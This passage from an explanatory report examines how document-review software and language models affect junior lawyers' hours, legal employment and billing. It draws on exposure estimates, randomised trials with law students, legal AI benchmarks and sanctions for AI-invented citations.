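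RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), published the same month, covered 57 cases at eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, processing for 19%, and collection for 8%. Outside law firms received about 70% of the money. The companies were not a representative sample, and none of them used predictive coding for review.

RAND cited a study by Equivio, which sold such software, that suggested the software could save about 80% of lawyers' review hours. Because review made up 73% of the total cost, this would cut the total by 58%, before software fees. If clients received the whole saving, a price elasticity of about 1.8 would keep review hours steady, compared with 3.1 for junior hours in the earlier worked example.

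Reviewers would still need five times as many documents to work the same hours. Some of that increase could happen without a price cut, because companies store more email each year. That part isn't evidence about *ε*, and treating it as a response to lower prices would greatly overstate how sensitive clients are to price.

### The 2011 prediction and what followed

Markoff's article appeared in March 2011 under the headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". He gave the example of a California company that had helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000, or under seven cents each. This isn't directly comparable with the 37 cents per document in the CBS case, because the studios' bill was largely for lawyers and paralegals who read documents, and people still had to read the ones that software picked out. A year later, MSL estimated that this reading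 cost $5 a document.

The boldest forecast in the article came from Mike Lynch, whose company Autonomy sold software of this kind. *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost* (Recht, 2011) reproduces his estimate that one lawyer could do work that once took 500, and that the newest programs could halve the headcount again. Lynch also expected the U.S. legal sector to employ fewer people.

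Total employment of lawyers and paralegals nevertheless grew. Remus and Levy report that the number of US lawyers grew by 1.9% a year between 2007 and 2013, although the value of legal services fell slightly after inflation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 728,000 lawyer jobs in 2010 and 824,000 in 2018, a rise of 13%. Jobs for paralegals and legal assistants rose by 27% over the same period, from about 256,000 to 326,000.

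These totals show that the profession did not shrink as predicted, but they don't show who lost review work. If a firm replaced ten associates with ten contract lawyers at much lower pay, the official count of lawyers would not change. Paralegals may have gained some of the work, but they also do many other tasks.

Data on costs are even more limited. No official series tracks the price of document review, and RAND urged companies to keep better records of their spending. It also judged that pay for contract reviewers in the United States had probably fallen as low as it would go by 2012, so any large savings after that would have to come from fewer hours of review.

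### Growing volumes, outsourcing and the recession

The growth in documents may have absorbed the savings. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that digital documents did not lower the cost of discovery, because each side used the larger volume to burden the other. This fits the Publicis case, where a dispute about jobs at one public relations firm involved three million emails. The growth in documents would explain why reviewers still had plenty to do, but not why associates did less of the work.

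Outsourcing explains the decline in junior associates' document review better than predictive coding does. According to Remus and Levy, clients had been pressing firms for more than a decade to use contract lawyers and cheaper suppliers abroad, and much of the associates' review work had gone by the 2008 financial crisis. In 2012, when courts were just beginning to accept predictive coding, lawyers at the largest firms billed only 6% of their time to document review. RAND found that companies were moving even the first reading of documents from their usual law firms to vendors and specialised review firms.

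*Robots Versus Aliens*, a 2011 post on Dorf on Law, argued that American lawyers would have lost most of the jobs at risk from software anyway, since firms were already sending the work abroad. The post also questioned why clients had ever paid several hundred dollars an hour for associates to do work that paralegals or contract lawyers could do just as well.

The recession is the most likely cause of the sudden drop in hiring. Liberman wrote in Language Log that it was the main cause of the surplus of young lawyers, that law schools had made the surplus worse by recruiting too many students, and that electronic discovery had played a minor part at best. The recession also gave clients more power to refuse to pay for new lawyers. According to a 2011 press report cited by Remus and Levy, 20% of corporate legal departments would not allow first- or second-year lawyers to work on their matters.

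The timing supports Liberman. At the end of 2011, RAND could not find any publicised case in which a named party had used predictive coding, so the method is very unlikely to have caused the collapse in hiring two years earlier. Older software, such as keyword search and programs that remove duplicate documents, may have contributed, but firms had used it through years of strong hiring.

The three accounts are compatible, and each covers a different part of what happened. None of them shows how many contract lawyers lost work after 2012, when predictive coding began to spread. Contract lawyers were by then the people most exposed to it, and they barely appear in the statistics.

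People often credit or blame document review software for changes that outsourcing or a recession explains. The dates usually reveal this mistake, because the change began before many people used the software. Another sign is an equal fall in work that the software doesn't affect. If a firm hires fewer associates for courtroom work as well as for document review, the software is unlikely to be the main reason.

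### What the case predicts about language models

The history of document review suggests that a large saving on one task can have little effect on the number of lawyers. It also suggests that routine work may pass from associates to lower-paid workers before software takes it over. Remus and Levy note the same sequence in medical dictation, which moved from American secretaries to typists in the Philippines and other countries, and then to speech recognition. In such cases, the software mostly replaces the lower-paid workers, and the entry-level jobs in law firms are already gone.

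Predictive coding is a weaker precedent for tools that also draft and reason. It sorted documents, but lawyers still read the important ones, researched the law and wrote the motions. An associate with less to review could move to those tasks. A language model can help with all of them, which leaves less other work for a displaced junior lawyer to take on. The total effect on junior lawyers' hours could therefore be much larger than it was with predictive coding, even if language models save less time on each task.

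A brief is also harder to check than document review decisions. A reviewer's decision is usually a yes or a no, so a lawyer can estimate the error rate of a million decisions by checking a few thousand. But a lawyer has to check all of a brief, because a single invented case can ruin it.

The spread of predictive coding is a poor guide to how quickly newer legal automation will spread. RAND listed several obstacles to predictive coding, including the lack of court approval and law firms' reluctance to give up a source of revenue. Court approval matters less for a research memo or a first draft that never leaves the firm, because no opponent has to agree to the method. Losing revenue remains a concern wherever firms bill by the hour.

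Growth in volume may protect jobs less in due diligence and standard contracts than it did in document review. Companies produced more email each year whether or not review became cheaper, so reviewers had more to read. But a company won't sign five times as many leases just because software can read them faster. Most of the extra work would have to come from clients who buy more of it when the price falls.

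## Estimating how many hours software could take over

Researchers have used two methods to estimate how much legal work software could do. Some score whole occupations from written descriptions of their tasks. Others start from records of how lawyers spend their time and estimate how much of it software could save on each task. The best-known results, 3.5%, 13% and 44%, are not directly comparable because they measure different things. All three predate today's language models.

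### Scoring occupations from task descriptions

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills in each job. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving a 1 if they thought computers could do every task in the job and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O\*NET ratings of things that were hard for computers, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and used it to calculate the probabilities for all 702 occupations.

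Lawyers scored 3.5% and paralegals 94%. Both were among the 70 occupations the researchers labelled by hand, lawyers with a 0 and paralegals with a 1, so the scores partly reflect the researchers' judgment. The scores did not always match the labels, since judicial law clerks, who research and draft for judges, were labelled 1 but scored only 41%.

The 3.5% is the estimated chance that computers could do a lawyer's whole job within "perhaps a decade or two", not a share of lawyers or of their hours. An occupation could lose most of its tasks to software and still get a 0. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, and the number of paralegals in the United States was still growing five years later.

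The scores also depend on how a country groups its jobs. Legal Cheek's *Solicitors and barristers among professionals least likely to be replaced by robots* (2015) reported a British version in which solicitors and barristers again scored 3.5%, but paralegals, grouped under "legal associate professionals", scored only 66%.

Ten years after the first scores, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated the share of each job's work that AI could do. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), they judged that AI could take over 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O\*NET, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. One of the 13 is checking whether something complies with a standard. They therefore counted evaluating a complicated insurance claim (level 4) as work AI could do, but not ruling on a complicated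 court motion (level 6).

They then averaged the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to important and complex ones. The result was 44% for legal occupations and 25% for all US work. When they assumed much more powerful AI, the 25% rose only to 27%, presumably because they still counted the other 26 kinds of activity as ones AI could not do.

### Reading "44% of tasks" as "44% of jobs"

Goldman Sachs's 44% figure measures exposure, the share of work tasks that AI could do. The most common mistake is to read it as 44% of jobs, which is easy to do because Goldman Sachs's own chart is headed "share of industry employment". Displacement, the number of jobs or hours that people actually lose, also depends on whether firms adopt the software, how much checking it needs and whether clients buy more legal services.

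An average also hides differences between jobs. If a firm has three lawyers for every paralegal, and AI could do 35% of each lawyer's work and 71% of each paralegal's, the average is 44%. Hatzius and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that AI would replace workers in occupations with at least 50% exposure and assist most of the others. Under that assumption, the firm would lose its paralegals, a quarter of its staff, and keep all its lawyers. Hatzius and colleagues used the same assumption to estimate that AI would replace 7% of US jobs and assist 63%.

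The bank's later estimates still put displacement below exposure. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) projected that AI would displace 6–7% of US workers (range 3% to 14%), or 2.5% if companies everywhere adopted the uses of AI that existed then. It listed legal assistants, but not lawyers, among the occupations at highest risk. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the same economists thought AI could automate 25% of all work hours.

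Converting such figures into numbers of legal jobs is error-prone. Artificial Lawyer's *Updated, Around 17% of Legal Jobs At AI Risk* (2025) corrected the site's first reading of a Goldman Sachs chart. The 17% came from dividing 228,000 legal jobs at risk by 1,322,000 US lawyers. But the 228,000 probably include paralegals and legal assistants. If so, the denominator should include them too, which would lower the share.

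### Measuring lawyers' time from invoices

Remus and Levy started from the hours recorded in invoices that law firms had sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015. The invoices for 2014 alone were worth $2.31 billion. Lawyers had marked each entry with one of 114 standard task codes, and Remus and Levy grouped these codes into 13 kinds of task. After interviewing software developers and lawyers, they judged whether the software of the time would have a strong, moderate or light effect on each kind of task.

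To turn these ratings into hours, Remus and Levy assumed that software would replace 85% of lawyers' time on document review. They used 19% for moderate effects, based on a study of a bank's back office, and 5% for light effects, based on a study of electronic medical records. The table summarizes their results for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

| Expected effect | Tasks | Assumed cut in hours | Share of all lawyers' hours | Share of hours of associates in their first two years |
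|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review | 85% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, drafting standard documents, case management, due diligence, legal research | 19% | 39.7% | 34.9% |
| Light | Court appearances, legal writing, advising clients, fact investigation, other communication, negotiation, document management | 5% | 56.0% | 56.3% |

Remus and Levy estimated that adopting all the software at once would cut lawyers' hours by about 13%. Document review accounts for only 3.5 percentage points of that cut, because firms had already moved most of it elsewhere. Spread over five years, the cut would be about 2.5% a year, compared with average productivity growth of just under 1.5% a year in US business at the time.

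The basic calculation assumes that the amount of legal work stays the same whatever its price (a price elasticity of zero). ABA Journal's *Will technology create a lawyer 'jobs-pocalypse'?* reported the result as a 13% drop in lawyer employment. Remus and Levy also used the word "employment", but their figure is a reduction in hours.

Invoices don't accurately show how lawyers spend their time. Legal research makes up only 0.5% of the hours, which is hard to believe. A research director at a large firm told Remus and Levy that clients dislike paying for research, so billing lawyers may record it as "legal analysis and strategy" or not bill it at all. "Legal analysis and strategy" is a vague category that makes up 28.5% of the hours and contributes more to the 13% estimate than document review does. Invoices also omit the junior lawyers' hours that firms write off, some of which are probably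 routine.

The sample also leaves out contract lawyers and lawyers who practise alone, who make up about 40% of practising lawyers in the United States. Remus and Levy acknowledged that their estimate would be too low if lawyers who practise alone spend much of their time on simple wills, divorce papers and similar documents, because companies such as LegalZoom sell templates for these directly to the public.

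### Ratings that language models have overtaken

The rating for legal writing is now the most outdated. Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013 that computers would soon do this work, but in 2017 Remus and Levy rated computers' effect on it as light. They argued that a computer could not work with precedent, since the same case can support two opposing positions. Language models now draft briefs that argue from precedent, although they sometimes cite cases that do not exist. Legal writing took up 11.4% of hours at the largest firms and 17.7% at the others, so a higher rating would change the estimate more outside the largest firms.

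The ratings for research and due diligence are also too low. Remus and Levy expected software to find a problematic contract term only if its training examples included something similar. A lawyer can now ask a language model to point out anything unusual in a lease without training it on examples first. Their ratings for court appearances and for the face-to-face parts of negotiation and fact-finding remain more accurate.

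The table below uses the same invoices to make a rough update of the estimate. The second column applies Remus and Levy's original assumptions to each rank. The third instead assumes that software saves half the time spent on legal writing, standard documents, due diligence and research. The fourth adds the same saving for legal analysis and strategy. The 50% figure is a guess, which can be replaced with results from timed tests.

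| | Original assumptions | Half of writing, drafting, due diligence and research | Half of analysis and strategy as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associates in their first two years | 17% | 24% | 31% |
| Other associates | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| Partners | 12% | 19% | 28% |

For the newest associates, *a* is therefore between about a quarter and a third. The earlier worked example assumed 50%, which looks too high for a large firm's work as a whole, though it may suit matters with many documents.

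Partners' savings are almost as large as those of new associates. Remus and Levy had also found no strong link between how easily software could do a task and the seniority of the lawyers who did it. New associates spent more of their time than partners on document review, but also more on fact investigation, which often means interviewing people.

The basic calculation assumed that software saves no senior time. If software saves time at every rank, the client's bill falls much further for each junior hour lost. If firms pass all the savings on to clients, a price elasticity of demand between about 1 and 1.3 would keep new associates' hours steady in all three scenarios, compared with 3.1 in the worked example.

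That result is probably too optimistic because it assumes software saves the same share of time on a task whoever does it. A partner may spend an hour of "analysis and strategy" on a difficult client call, while a first-year may spend it on a memo that a language model can draft. If software saved only the newest associates' time, the elasticity would have to be above 5, because they billed just 18% of the hours and account for an even smaller share of the bill. The amount of senior time saved therefore matters as much as the amount of junior time saved.

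### What people use AI for in 2026

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compares what language models could do with what people use them for. It combines ratings of whether a model could at least double the speed of a task with data on whether people use Claude, the company's own model, for that task at work. Tasks that Claude does on its own count fully, and tasks in which it assists a person count half. Because the study weights tasks by the time workers spend on them, its scores are closer to a measure of hours than the 44% figure is.

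In computer and mathematical jobs, language models could speed up 94% of the work by this measure, but actual use covered only 33%. Fortune (2026) lists law among the other fields where AI could in theory cover most tasks, though use in most fields is far lower. Anthropic attributes such gaps partly to legal constraints, the need for particular software and the time people spend checking results, and all three apply to law firms. The study cites representing clients in court as an example of work AI still cannot do.

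Anthropic's usage scores miss lawyers who use other companies' models, and the investment firm Apollo (2026) treats the scores as a lower bound on adoption. But they could also overstate adoption, because a task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most lawyers still do it by hand. The ratings of what AI could do are probably too low now, because they reflect the models of early 2023.

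The rankings have changed a great deal since 2013, when lawyers seemed among the safest workers. According to Quartz (2026), paralegals, legal assistants and junior associates are at or near the top of most exposure rankings. The position of junior associates is somewhat less certain, because O\*NET has a single entry for all lawyers. Rankings based on it have no separate score for first-years, whose exposure has to be inferred from the tasks they usually do.

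### Forecasts of legal job losses

The most widely quoted warning came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He gave no separate figure for law. Anthropic's own study found no systematic rise in unemployment by early 2026 among the workers most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

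In Australia, the business futurist Morris Misel told LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, that more than 10,000 legal roles could disappear by 2036, including many junior ones. LSJ gives no model behind the number. It doesn't say how many roles there would otherwise be, or how many of the 10,000 would be graduate jobs, so nobody could use the number to plan a graduate intake. Elizabeth Engelos, a law academic at Griffith University, told the magazine that the effect on graduate jobs is impossible to predict.

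MinterEllison's decision to cut its graduate intake by almost a third because of AI is firmer evidence, but it covers one firm in one year. Four other large firms in Australia also reduced their intakes and denied that AI was the reason. Extending MinterEllison's cut over ten years would mean assuming that other firms will follow and that MinterEllison will keep cutting.

Laina Chan, a barrister who runs the legal AI company MiAI Law, expects pressure on the number of junior lawyers in some practice areas if firms keep billing by the hour and relying on many associates per partner. If firms move to fixed fees and serve more people, Chan thinks the market for legal work could grow and the profession may not need fewer graduates.

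## Testing how much time AI saves on legal tasks

The rough estimate of junior hours assumed that software halves the time lawyers spend on writing, standard documents, due diligence and research. Randomised trials have found smaller savings, mostly between 12% and 37% of the time a task takes, but they tested law students using models that are now out of date. Newer models can write a whole memo or due diligence report on their own, but most of these documents have at least one error or omission, so a lawyer has to check them.

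### The first trial, with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis, run in the summer of 2023. In the trial, 59 students from the University of Minnesota did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. After about two hours of video training, one group used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for the first two tasks in the table, and the other group used it for the last two. Each group did its remaining tasks without AI, as a comparison for the other group.

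| Task | Time limit | Change in time with GPT-4 | Change in grade (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit | 5 hours | −24.1% | +0.17 |
| Contract between a homeowner and a painter | 2 hours | −32.1% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | 1 hour | −21.1% | +0.07 |
| Memo to a client about a warning label | 5 hours | −11.8% | −0.07 |

The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI. On average, GPT-4 barely changed the quality of the work. On the tasks where it improved grades, the students who did worst without it gained the most. Slow and fast students saved about the same amount of time.

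Students recorded their own hours and stopped when they would have been comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. The measured savings therefore account for the time students spent checking their work, but not the time a supervisor would spend reviewing it. Choi and colleagues consider the savings a lower bound, because tools have improved and lawyers get more practice with them than the students did. But the students received the facts and most of the law they needed. A lawyer on a real matter has to gather these first, and a drafting tool may not speed that up.

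### A reasoning model and a legal research tool

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Vincent AI looks up legal sources and bases its answer on them. Vincent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, according to the trial's registration (Barry, 2024, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*), so the trial can't show how much of the difference between the tools came from looking up sources.

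Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes an experiment from October 2024 in which 127 law students from Minnesota and Michigan each did six tasks, two without AI and two with each of two AI tools. The tasks were to write a client email, a memo for a partner, a confidentiality agreement, a motion to combine two cases and a letter about a ban on working for competitors, and to analyse a complaint.

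In the 2025 working paper, Vincent and o1-preview both saved time on five of the six tasks. The savings were 14–37% with Vincent and 12–28% with o1-preview, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Unlike GPT-4, both tools also clearly improved quality on four tasks, by 8–15% with Vincent and 10–28% with o1-preview. Neither improved the confidentiality agreement, the only task from deal work.

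The published article reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks. The first working paper reported gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. The number of participants may also have changed. In *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, Clio, which now sells Vincent, puts it at 137 for the published version.

The larger productivity gains probably reflect better quality as well as time saved. If quality stays the same, a 130% gain means doing the same work in 57% less time, but the largest time saving in the working paper was 37%, which alone raises output per hour by only 59%. The time savings are therefore the right figures to use for *a* in the basic calculation.

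The working paper also counted hallucinations, meaning made-up facts or sources. Graders found 11 in the work done with o1-preview, three in the work done with Vincent and four in the work done without AI. Each condition covered about 254 assignments, so all three rates were low. The difference between Vincent and no AI is too small to draw a conclusion from, and even the difference between o1-preview and no AI could be due to chance.

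### Checking debt cases for a court

Students in both of these trials mostly wrote documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool for reviewing documents. If someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but it should first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gives a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the passages that support it.

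In a study by Worledge and colleagues, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each after 80 minutes of training, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the AI tool took 25.9% less time per requirement and were right 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative improvement of 6.0%. The tool saved the most time when students would otherwise have searched many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. The researchers suggest looking for tasks in which people can check an answer faster than they can find it.

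The time saved also depends on the kind of help AI provides. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. Highlights direct readers to the original text, but a careful reader still has to check a summary against it.

Students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that students without the tool had answered correctly. Although the benefit from correct recommendations outweighed the harm from this over-reliance, adding a human reviewer doesn't remove every error.

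### Practising lawyers and newer models

Evidence from practising lawyers is weaker. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people access to paid AI tools for one to two months, and 90% said they had become more productive. Only a quarter reported a "medium to high" increase, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. The study had no comparison group without AI, because the researchers randomised only who received extra support. Worledge and colleagues also mention a test in which four software lawyers saved substantial time, but the test didn't measure changes in accuracy.

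The London-based firm Ashurst found in its own five-month trial that AI halved its lawyers' drafting time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says*. This saving is larger than in any of the student trials. Lawyers who know their firm's documents may benefit more from the software, but a firm that has invested in AI also has an interest in a good result.

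Newer models probably save more time than the trials measured. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time taken by a further 8%. If the same were true of legal work, two years of progress would raise a 25% saving to about 37%. The gains were smaller for tasks in which the model also had to use other software, which is how AI now does much longer legal assignments.

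### Passing most criteria and passing all of them

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, opening files and running programs as needed. In one due diligence task, the agent reads a target company's contracts and an internal memo, then writes a report on what a change of ownership would trigger.

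*Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 criteria per task. Results are given as a criterion pass rate, which is the share of individual criteria that the work meets, and an all-pass rate, which is the share of tasks in which the work meets every criterion. A report that meets 57 of 60 criteria has a criterion pass rate of 95% but counts as a failure in the all-pass rate.

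Zhang and colleagues report that the best all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion, rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. In a separate run in June, the best model without extra software met about 83% of criteria. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on November 19, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks first, passing 27.1% of tasks and meeting 96.3% of criteria. Models released in November passed fewer tasks, including Gemini 4 Neon (19.6%), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (16.3%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (5.0%).

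These figures give only a rough trend. Harvey ran the May test itself and Vals AI ran the later ones. The November version also dropped 17 criteria that no model could have met. It has only 120 tasks, so a score of 27% has a standard error of about four points, and the rise from 25% to 27% could easily be noise.

Most of the gap between the criterion pass rate and the share of tasks completed arises because a task counts as complete only if the model meets every criterion. If a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 60 criteria, independently of the others, it would meet all of them in about 10% of tasks (0.963^60). The real figure is higher because misses cluster in the harder tasks. At 99% per criterion, the same calculation gives 55%. A small improvement in the criterion pass rate could therefore produce a sudden jump in completed tasks.

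Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is stricter. It gives no credit for a document with a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, released in November, leads the benchmark. It passes 20.8% of tasks, meets 94.4% of criteria, and makes about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria, 96.0%, but passes only 8.9% of tasks and averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task. A firm choosing between the two by the share of criteria met would pick Muse Spark, despite its much higher rate of material hallucinations.

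An all-pass rate of 27% doesn't measure how much of the work software can replace, because a draft that misses two criteria may still save hours. An associate's first draft might miss some criteria too, but nobody knows how many. Geng and Liu (2026) point out in *Parthenon Law* that no lawyers have done the tasks under controlled conditions. They estimate that a lawyer needs 12.6 hours per task and their system about ten minutes, which would make the system roughly 70 times faster. But they measured neither figure, and the ten minutes don't include a lawyer's review.

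An earlier test, a 2025 study by Vals AI, did include lawyers. Every AI tool did better than the lawyers at summarising documents, and Harvey's tool matched them at putting events in order (LawSites, *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study*, 2025). The tasks were short and separate, and the lawyers all came from one legal service provider, Cognia Law (Law360, *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*).

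Most of this testing involves companies with a commercial interest in the results. Harvey wrote the tasks and criteria for its benchmark, and Artificial Analysis developed the current version with Harvey's help. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which produces three other legal benchmarks, two of them with the legal AI companies Ivo and Crosby. The best models scored between 50% and 58% on these three, and none completed a whole matter on the one that tests long legal reasoning. A vendor chooses the tasks in its own benchmark and may gain from showing that its product does well or that general models fall short, though the benchmark can still be sound.

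### What remains after checking

The net saving from AI is the drafting time saved, minus the extra time spent checking, minus the expected cost of errors that checking misses. The expected cost is the chance of a missed error multiplied by what it would cost.

Suppose an associate who bills $400 an hour needs 20 hours to research and write a motion, and software saves ten of them. The associate then spends an extra six minutes checking each of 30 citations, and a partner who bills $900 an hour spends an extra hour reading the draft. Even after these checks, suppose a one in 500 chance remains that an invented case reaches the court and costs the firm $100,000 in penalties, repeated work and lost fees.

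| | Associate hours | Partner hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting time saved | −10 | 0 | $4,000 |
| Checking citations | +3 | 0 | −$1,200 |
| Reading the draft more carefully | 0 | +1 | −$900 |
| Expected cost of an error | 0 | 0 | −$200 |
| Net | −7 | +1 | $1,700 |

In this example, software that halves drafting time cuts the associate's hours by 35% but adds an hour of the partner's time, so the net saving is only 21% of the associate's $8,000 cost. The student trials did not measure supervisors' time, so they would overstate a firm's saving.

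The associate could save another $1,200 by not checking the citations, but this is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a $100,000 loss by less than 1.2 percentage points. In the 2024 trial, work done with o1-preview had nearly three more hallucinations per 100 assignments than work done without AI. Most such errors would cost far less than $100,000, but a firm that files hundreds of motions a year would be taking a serious risk by skipping the check.

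Lawyers can check the output of AI software quickly when it points them to the evidence. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one defender described a tool that saved two hours by showing where to fast forward in a recording. Public defenders also stressed that they would always verify the output.

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* divides citation errors into five types. A database lookup can catch two of them: cases that don't exist and cases with the wrong name. Catching the other three, which include misquotations and real cases that don't support the argument, requires the text of the court's opinion. The slowest part of the checking therefore still has to be done even if a tool cites only real cases, which eliminates just the easiest part.

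### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts imposed a record $145,000 in penalties for AI misuse in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clio. One lawyer in Oregon accounted for $109,700 of this, which suggests that most penalties are small. By July, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,700 decisions worldwide that involved material fabricated by AI.

Large firms and lawyers who use specialised software also file documents with errors. In spring 2026, a partner at the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with fabricated citations and misquoted statutes, according to The News International's *Lawyering is thinking* (2026). In April, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a legal AI tool from Westlaw, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).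 A firm that charges $1,000 an hour probably loses more money by embarrassing a client than by paying a fine.

The best-known error rates for AI legal research tools are probably too high for current versions. In *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). The queries were difficult, and LLRX warns that the products tested appear to be older versions.

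### Whose hours change

Juniors could do some of the checking that falls to partners, but over-reliance on AI limits how much partners can depend on their work. An associate who has accepted an invented case as real will pass it on with confidence. Opposing lawyers and court staff also do some of the extra work when they look for cases that don't exist.

AI can also move checking to junior people. In Los Angeles, experienced court attorneys now review the debt cases, but the court is considering giving the work to clerks, and clerking is a common first job for law graduates. If a tool makes beginners accurate enough, it could create more work for them there, even though each review would take less time. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses a separate trial on whether students learn from working with AI, which is relevant to how long junior people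 would remain beginners.

### Turning a faster task into a smaller firm

These results measure the saving on one task, and the most common mistake is to apply it to a whole firm. The Los Angeles court reviews up to 30,000 debt cases a year at about four minutes each, which takes up to 2,000 hours. A 25.9% saving would free up to about 520 hours, less than a third of one lawyer's billable year. The court might instead keep spending four minutes on each case and catch more errors. Worledge and colleagues found that the court had granted all 92 requests in one sample, although six had defects serious enough to justify rejection.

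Extreme figures for time saved usually describe a single narrow task. Best Law Firms' *Law Firm AI ROI* repeats an example in which software cut the time an associate needed to respond to a complaint from 16 hours to three or four minutes. A firm that did this 50 times a year would save about 800 hours, less than half of one associate's working year. Readers can't tell how much time a firm saves overall from a multiple such as "100 times faster" unless they also know how often the task comes up and who checks the result.

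Savings also shrink because people don't use the software for every suitable task. If it saves 25% of the time on tasks that fill 40% of an associate's hours, and the associate uses it for half of that work, total hours fall by 5%. Clients may forbid AI on some matters, as Zhang and colleagues note. Deloitte's survey of 25,000 UK employees found that most now use AI at work but the majority gain very little time or output from it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026). The survey covered all kinds of work, so lawyers may gain more.

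The trial results can replace the 50% guess in the earlier estimate of *a*. With a 25% time saving on the same tasks, *a* for a large firm's newest associates falls from between a quarter and a third to about a fifth. If newer models save 37%, *a* is about a quarter. Both figures assume that associates use the software wherever it helps. They also include about seven percentage points from document review, which none of these trials tested.

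## Whether the savings reach clients

Software may save a fifth to a quarter of a new associate's hours, but clients benefit only if their bills fall too. Law firms don't publish what the same work cost before and after adopting AI, so evidence on pass-through (*φ*), the share of the saving that reaches clients, has to come indirectly from rates, revenue and the fees of fixed-price firms.

### Hourly bills and fixed fees

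Under hourly billing, the client gets the whole saving at first. In the earlier worked example, software removed 30 junior hours at $400 each, and the bill fell from $60,000 to $48,000. The firm can take the saving back by raising its rates more than it otherwise would have. An extra 25% on every hourly rate would return the bill to $60,000. An extra 12.5% would bring it to $54,000, so half the saving would pass through to the client.

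Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving until the client renegotiates or a competitor offers to do the work for less, so it has a strong reason to use the software. Hourly billing passes the saving to the client immediately, but the firm has less reason to use the software because it loses revenue when it saves time, unless it raises its rate. Thomson Reuters describes firms whose tools cut ten hours of work to two. A firm charging $400 an hour would have to charge $2,000 an hour to earn the same amount.

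Under either arrangement, clients gain nothing when software replaces hours that the firm would have written off anyway.

Fixed fees remain uncommon, partly because each side waits for the other. In Thomson Reuters' interviews, corporate legal departments said they wanted firms to propose new kinds of pricing. Firms complained that clients convert these prices back into hourly rates and compare them with last year's.

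### What clients can judge and what they allow

Competition should push prices down as costs fall, but only if clients can tell which cheaper firms are good enough. Curl and colleagues call legal services "credence goods", meaning that buyers struggle to judge their quality even after using them. A company that wins a lawsuit may not know whether it won because of skilled lawyers or a strong case. Clients therefore rely on signs such as a firm's prestige, which a cheaper competitor can't acquire quickly.

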